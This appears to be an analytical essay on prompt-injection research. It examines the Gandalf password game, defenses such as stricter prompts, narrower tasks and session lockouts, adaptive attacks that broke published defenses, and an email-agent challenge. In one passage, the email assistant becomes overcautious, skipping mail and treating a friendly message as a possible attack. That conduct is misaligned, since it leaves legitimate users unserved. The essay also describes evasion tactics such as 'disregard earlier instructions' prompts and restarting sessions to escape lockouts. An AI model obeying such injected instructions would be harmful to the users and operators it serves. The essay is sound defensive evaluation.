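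The older models probably gave some replies of this kind too, so the figure of 0.87 may understate security against the attacks in the experiment. The error also makes comparisons between defenses less reliable, because the experiment is more likely to miss attacks stopped by the strong prompt than those stopped by the LLM checker or the substring check. Those two checks replace a blocked reply with a fixed message, which the search always finds, while the strong prompt leaves the model to word many of its own refusals.

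The same search produced the false-positive rates. With the strong prompt, GPT-4o refused none of the harmless prompts in either collection, while GPT-4o-mini refused 11.9% of the borderline ones. Better models may be able to follow strict instructions without turning away legitimate users. But GPT-4o often declined attacks in words that the search missed, and it may have declined some harmless requests the same way. Fewer than 60 borderline prompts were left after exclusions, so even a true refusal rate of 6% could have produced no refusals.

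## Narrower tasks, session lockouts and evidence from outside the game

Besides combining defenses, Pfister and colleagues recommend giving the model a narrower task and locking out users who keep setting off the defenses. They tested narrower tasks on live players, but lockouts only on recorded sessions.

### Narrower tasks

The table shows how many of the six levels players solved on average in each of the trial's three setups:

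| Setup | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Wizard chatbot | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Summarizer | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

With all three models, players got furthest against the general chatbot and least far against the summarizer. Most of the difference arose at level B, where 62.4% of players beat the general chatbot, compared with 38.4% for the wizard chatbot and 25.6% for the summarizer.

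"Gandalf the Red" calls these averages "encouraging evidence" for narrower applications. In a January 2025 post on Lakera's blog, Pfister and colleagues went further and called restricted applications "inherently more secure". The results at level A don't support that claim. The summarizer was already limited to its narrow task at that level, yet only 10% to 14% of attackers failed, about as many as with the general chatbot.

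For level B, Lakera kept the summarizer's written instructions from level A and added only two worked examples, in which the model describes a question instead of answering it. The attacker failure rate (AFR) rose to between 53% and 81%, depending on the model. A narrow task therefore seems to help mainly because it allows a stricter rule. A summarizer can treat every question as text to describe, but a general chatbot that did so would be useless.

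The wizard chatbot's results are harder to interpret. Its restriction only began at level B, where its instructions also banned any talk about the password. The general chatbot's instructions only banned revealing it, so the wizard's extra difficulty could come from the restriction or the broader ban. The wizard's advantage disappeared at some later levels. With GPT-3.5, the strong prompt at C3 stopped 58% of attackers in the wizard setup and 82% in the general one. The wizard's harder level B had probably removed more of the weak players, and the prompts and filters at the C levels also differed between setups.

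Pfister and colleagues also looked at which techniques worked in each setup. They trained a classifier to sort attacks into nine categories, using 100 to 200 hand-labeled prompts for each. They then estimated how often each category would succeed if attackers had to use it, adjusting for the level and the model. Attacks that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions had a success rate of about 0.5 against the summarizer and 0.2 against the general chatbot. (The paper's sentence lists the two figures in the reverse order, but only this reading fits its explanation.)

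A general chatbot already treats the player's message as an instruction, so telling it to ignore other instructions adds little. The summarizer treats the message as text to summarize, so an attacker first has to make the model follow it as an instruction. Against the two chatbots, players did better with requests at the edge of what the rules covered, such as asking for partial information or fiction. However, the adjustment doesn't account for skill, so any techniques that better players preferred will look more effective than they are.

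The researchers say developers should check whether a narrower task makes an application less useful, but the trial didn't measure this effect. For example, the summarizer's strong prompt tells the model to leave anything related to passwords out of its summary. A summary of a company's password policy would then omit the main subject, but the session completion rate (SCR) would count it as a success because the model hadn't refused anything.

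### Ending a session after repeated warnings

Checks on single prompts don't account for a user's earlier behavior. Players who beat a C level had often failed many times first, and the defenses had caught some of those attempts. The lockout rule counts the prompts that a defense flags in a session and ends the session when the count reaches a threshold, T.

To test the rule, Pfister and colleagues selected winning sessions from the C levels in which none of the three C defenses blocked the last prompt when it was sent again. They then ran all the prompts from those sessions through the same defenses and counted the flags. With T = 3 and flags from any defense counted, the lockout would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

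False alarms can lock out legitimate users too. If a session has L prompts and the defense flags each harmless prompt with probability p, the user avoids a lockout as long as the number of false alarms, K, stays below T:

SCR = P(K < T) = the sum, for k from 0 to T − 1, of (L choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ

Here, "L choose k" is the number of ways in which k of the L prompts could set off a false alarm. With GPT-4o-mini, the combined level blocked 32.2% of borderline prompts and 2.2% of ordinary ones. For sessions of ten prompts, slightly more than the trial's average of about eight, the formula gives these shares of legitimate sessions without a lockout:

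| Threshold (T) | Borderline prompts (p = 0.322) | Ordinary prompts (p = 0.022) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 2 | 12% | 98% |
| 3 | 33% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 59% | over 99.9% |

Pfister and colleagues write on the company's blog that blocking users after four suspicious prompts greatly improves security "without large impacts on usability." This is consistent with the calculation for ordinary prompts, but with borderline prompts, a limit of four would still lock out about 41% of legitimate users in ten-prompt sessions, which would hardly be acceptable for an IT support bot.

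SCR is also more lenient here than in the rest of the study, which in effect used T = 1. With T = 3, a user can have two requests refused and still count as fully served.

The formula also assumes that false alarms are independent, but they probably cluster, because someone who asks one question about passwords is likely to ask another. If 7% of users sent only borderline prompts and the rest never set off a false alarm, the average false-positive rate would still be about 2.2%, but a threshold of three would lock out almost 5% of all users instead of 0.1%. On the other hand, the researchers took their session lengths from attackers, because their harmless data consisted of single prompts. If legitimate users send fewer prompts, fewer of them would reach the threshold.

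### The problem with replaying old sessions

The main weakness of the lockout result is that no player faced a lockout. Players could send as many failed prompts as they liked, so they had no reason to be careful. Someone who knows the third warning ends the session might send fewer and subtler prompts, or practice on another copy of the model first. As in the layering experiment, players had also adapted their prompts to one defense at a time, which makes the combined defense more likely to flag those prompts.

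Attackers could also escape a lockout tied to a single session by starting a new one. In a later version of the game, clearing the browser's cache or switching devices was enough to make Lakera assign a player a new session. If each new session gave an attacker a one-in-four chance of success, five sessions would raise the chance of at least one success to about 76%. This is only an illustration, because the 25% of attacks that survived the lockout came from different players, not from repeated attempts by the same person. Tying the lockout to a verified account would make restarting harder.

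The 75% figure therefore means that most successful players set off repeated warnings when they had no reason to avoid them. That is useful for detecting careless attackers, but it doesn't show how many determined ones a lockout would stop. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that resending old prompts in their GPT-4o experiment loses the back-and-forth of real play, and the same applies to the lockout test.

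"Gandalf the Red" also acknowledges that the game covers only password extraction, and calls for tests on other applications before anyone draws general conclusions. It says that defenses are hard to compare fairly because some are stricter than others, that lockouts are only the simplest way to use a session's history, and that measures of usefulness need to cover more than blocked requests. These caveats fit the evidence better than the abstract, which presents narrower tasks, layering and adaptive defenses as "effective strategies" for LLM applications in general.

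Their list also includes automated attackers as varied and accurate as Gandalf's players. *PyRIT* (2024) describes an early attempt to automate the game. A red-teaming program used GPT-4o to write the attacks and extracted the passwords from the original levels 1 to 4, well short of level 7.

### Attackers with more skill and resources

Most of Gandalf's players were amateurs who could stop whenever they got bored. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied much stronger attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defenses, including protective prompts, extra training, filters and hidden test signals, with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defenses were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

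Two of the defenses mark or repeat parts of the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's request. As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks got past them, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The same method succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard, the filter that stopped every fixed attack in *AutoDojo*. In a competition with over 500 participants, people collectively broke every defense they faced. The automated search succeeded in only 69% of a selected set of cases.

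Nasr and colleagues write that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem, though they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. This is consistent with the Gandalf results because the two studies measure different things. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with ample resources could break a defense at all, and explicitly not how hard it was, while AFR measures how many ordinary players fail. One expert can still break a strong prompt that stops nine players in ten, and once a working attack is public, amateurs can copy it.

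Some of the automated attacks had advantages that an outsider would often lack. For example, the search program used against the filters was given the filter's confidence that each attempt was an attack. None of the 12 defenses was a session lockout. A lockout would hinder a program that needs many attempts more than a person who needs only a few, though an attacker who could rehearse on a private copy of the application would avoid much of that difficulty.

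### An email assistant that kept its secret

A public challenge in February 2026 seems to point the other way. Fernando Irarrázaval (2026) gave an AI assistant called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, and invited strangers to make it leak them. He described the result in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI assistants, and used the model Claude Opus 4.6. Its only special protection was about 15 lines of instructions. After three days, 1,600 senders had sent about 4,000 emails, and none had obtained the secrets. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the number of emails later reached 6,000, still without a leak.

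Gandalf's players would probably have beaten such a short set of instructions quickly in 2024. At level B, where a single sentence protected the password, only 20% of attackers failed against GPT-4. Irarrázaval thinks nobody succeeded against Fiu because Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Willison likewise credits AI companies' efforts to train their models to resist these attacks. But Irarrázaval didn't try a weaker model with the same instructions, so the challenge doesn't show how much of the result was due to the model rather than the prompt or the rules.

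The rules made attacking much harder than in Gandalf. According to the challenge's web page, hackmyclaw (2026), senders whose attempts failed got no reply, so they couldn't use a refusal to adjust the next attempt. A real attacker who hides instructions in an email often gets no reply either. Irarrázaval reports that most people made one-shot attempts, and he considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant more dangerous. The assistant also checked its inbox only every three hours, so it probably saw many attacks together, which would have made even a subtle one look suspicious.

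The challenge also didn't measure how useful the assistant remained. After a few hundred attacks, it started skipping emails it considered probable attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. When someone sent a screenshot to congratulate it on the challenge's popularity, it responded that this could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. An assistant that treated a normal inbox this way would miss legitimate mail, but the challenge had no set of ordinary emails to measure how often.

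If all 6,000 failed attempts had been independent and equally good, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000. That estimate doesn't cover better attacks, and Willison still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), an earlier public challenge, was closer to Gandalf because its participants adapted their emails as they tried to make an assistant use its tools without permission.

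### From passwords to AI agents

Lakera has since extended the game to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in steps and can use tools. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) used a closed trial of this version, Gandalf Agent Breaker, to build the security benchmark in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. Pfister, the paper's corresponding author, lists an email address at Check Point, which bought Lakera.

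The 947 participants attacked ten simulated applications. Their goals included stealing data, planting false content and misusing an agent's tools. This range of goals addresses the complaint that Gandalf only tests password extraction. The game assigned each player one of seven models at random and scored every attack from 0 to 100. Players needed more than 75 points to advance. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935, or about 6%, exceeded that score.

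The researchers sent the successful attacks to all seven models again and used the 210 that worked best to test 34 models. Most models did better when they could reason step by step before answering, though two of the smallest did worse. Bazinska and colleagues note that an earlier study reached a different conclusion about reasoning. Without reasoning, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models generally scored better, but the two most capable ranked eighth and fourteenth.

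The models' rankings also depended on what the attacker was trying to change, such as the text of a reply or the use of a tool. Developers therefore have a reason to test a model on their own application, as Pfister and colleagues recommended doing to measure usefulness. The benchmark doesn't measure usefulness, and Bazinska and colleagues tell developers to weigh its scores against performance on the intended task.

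The 210 attacks are also a fixed list, although people wrote them while adapting to a live system. Players could adapt to only seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models such as GPT-5.1 faced attacks developed against other models, so their scores may overstate how safe they would be against players who could adapt to them. Outsiders can run the benchmark's code, but Lakera withheld the strongest attacks to prevent misuse and make it harder for companies to train models on them. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1, the published attacks score 0.18 on average, compared with 0.56 for the 210 that produced the rankings.
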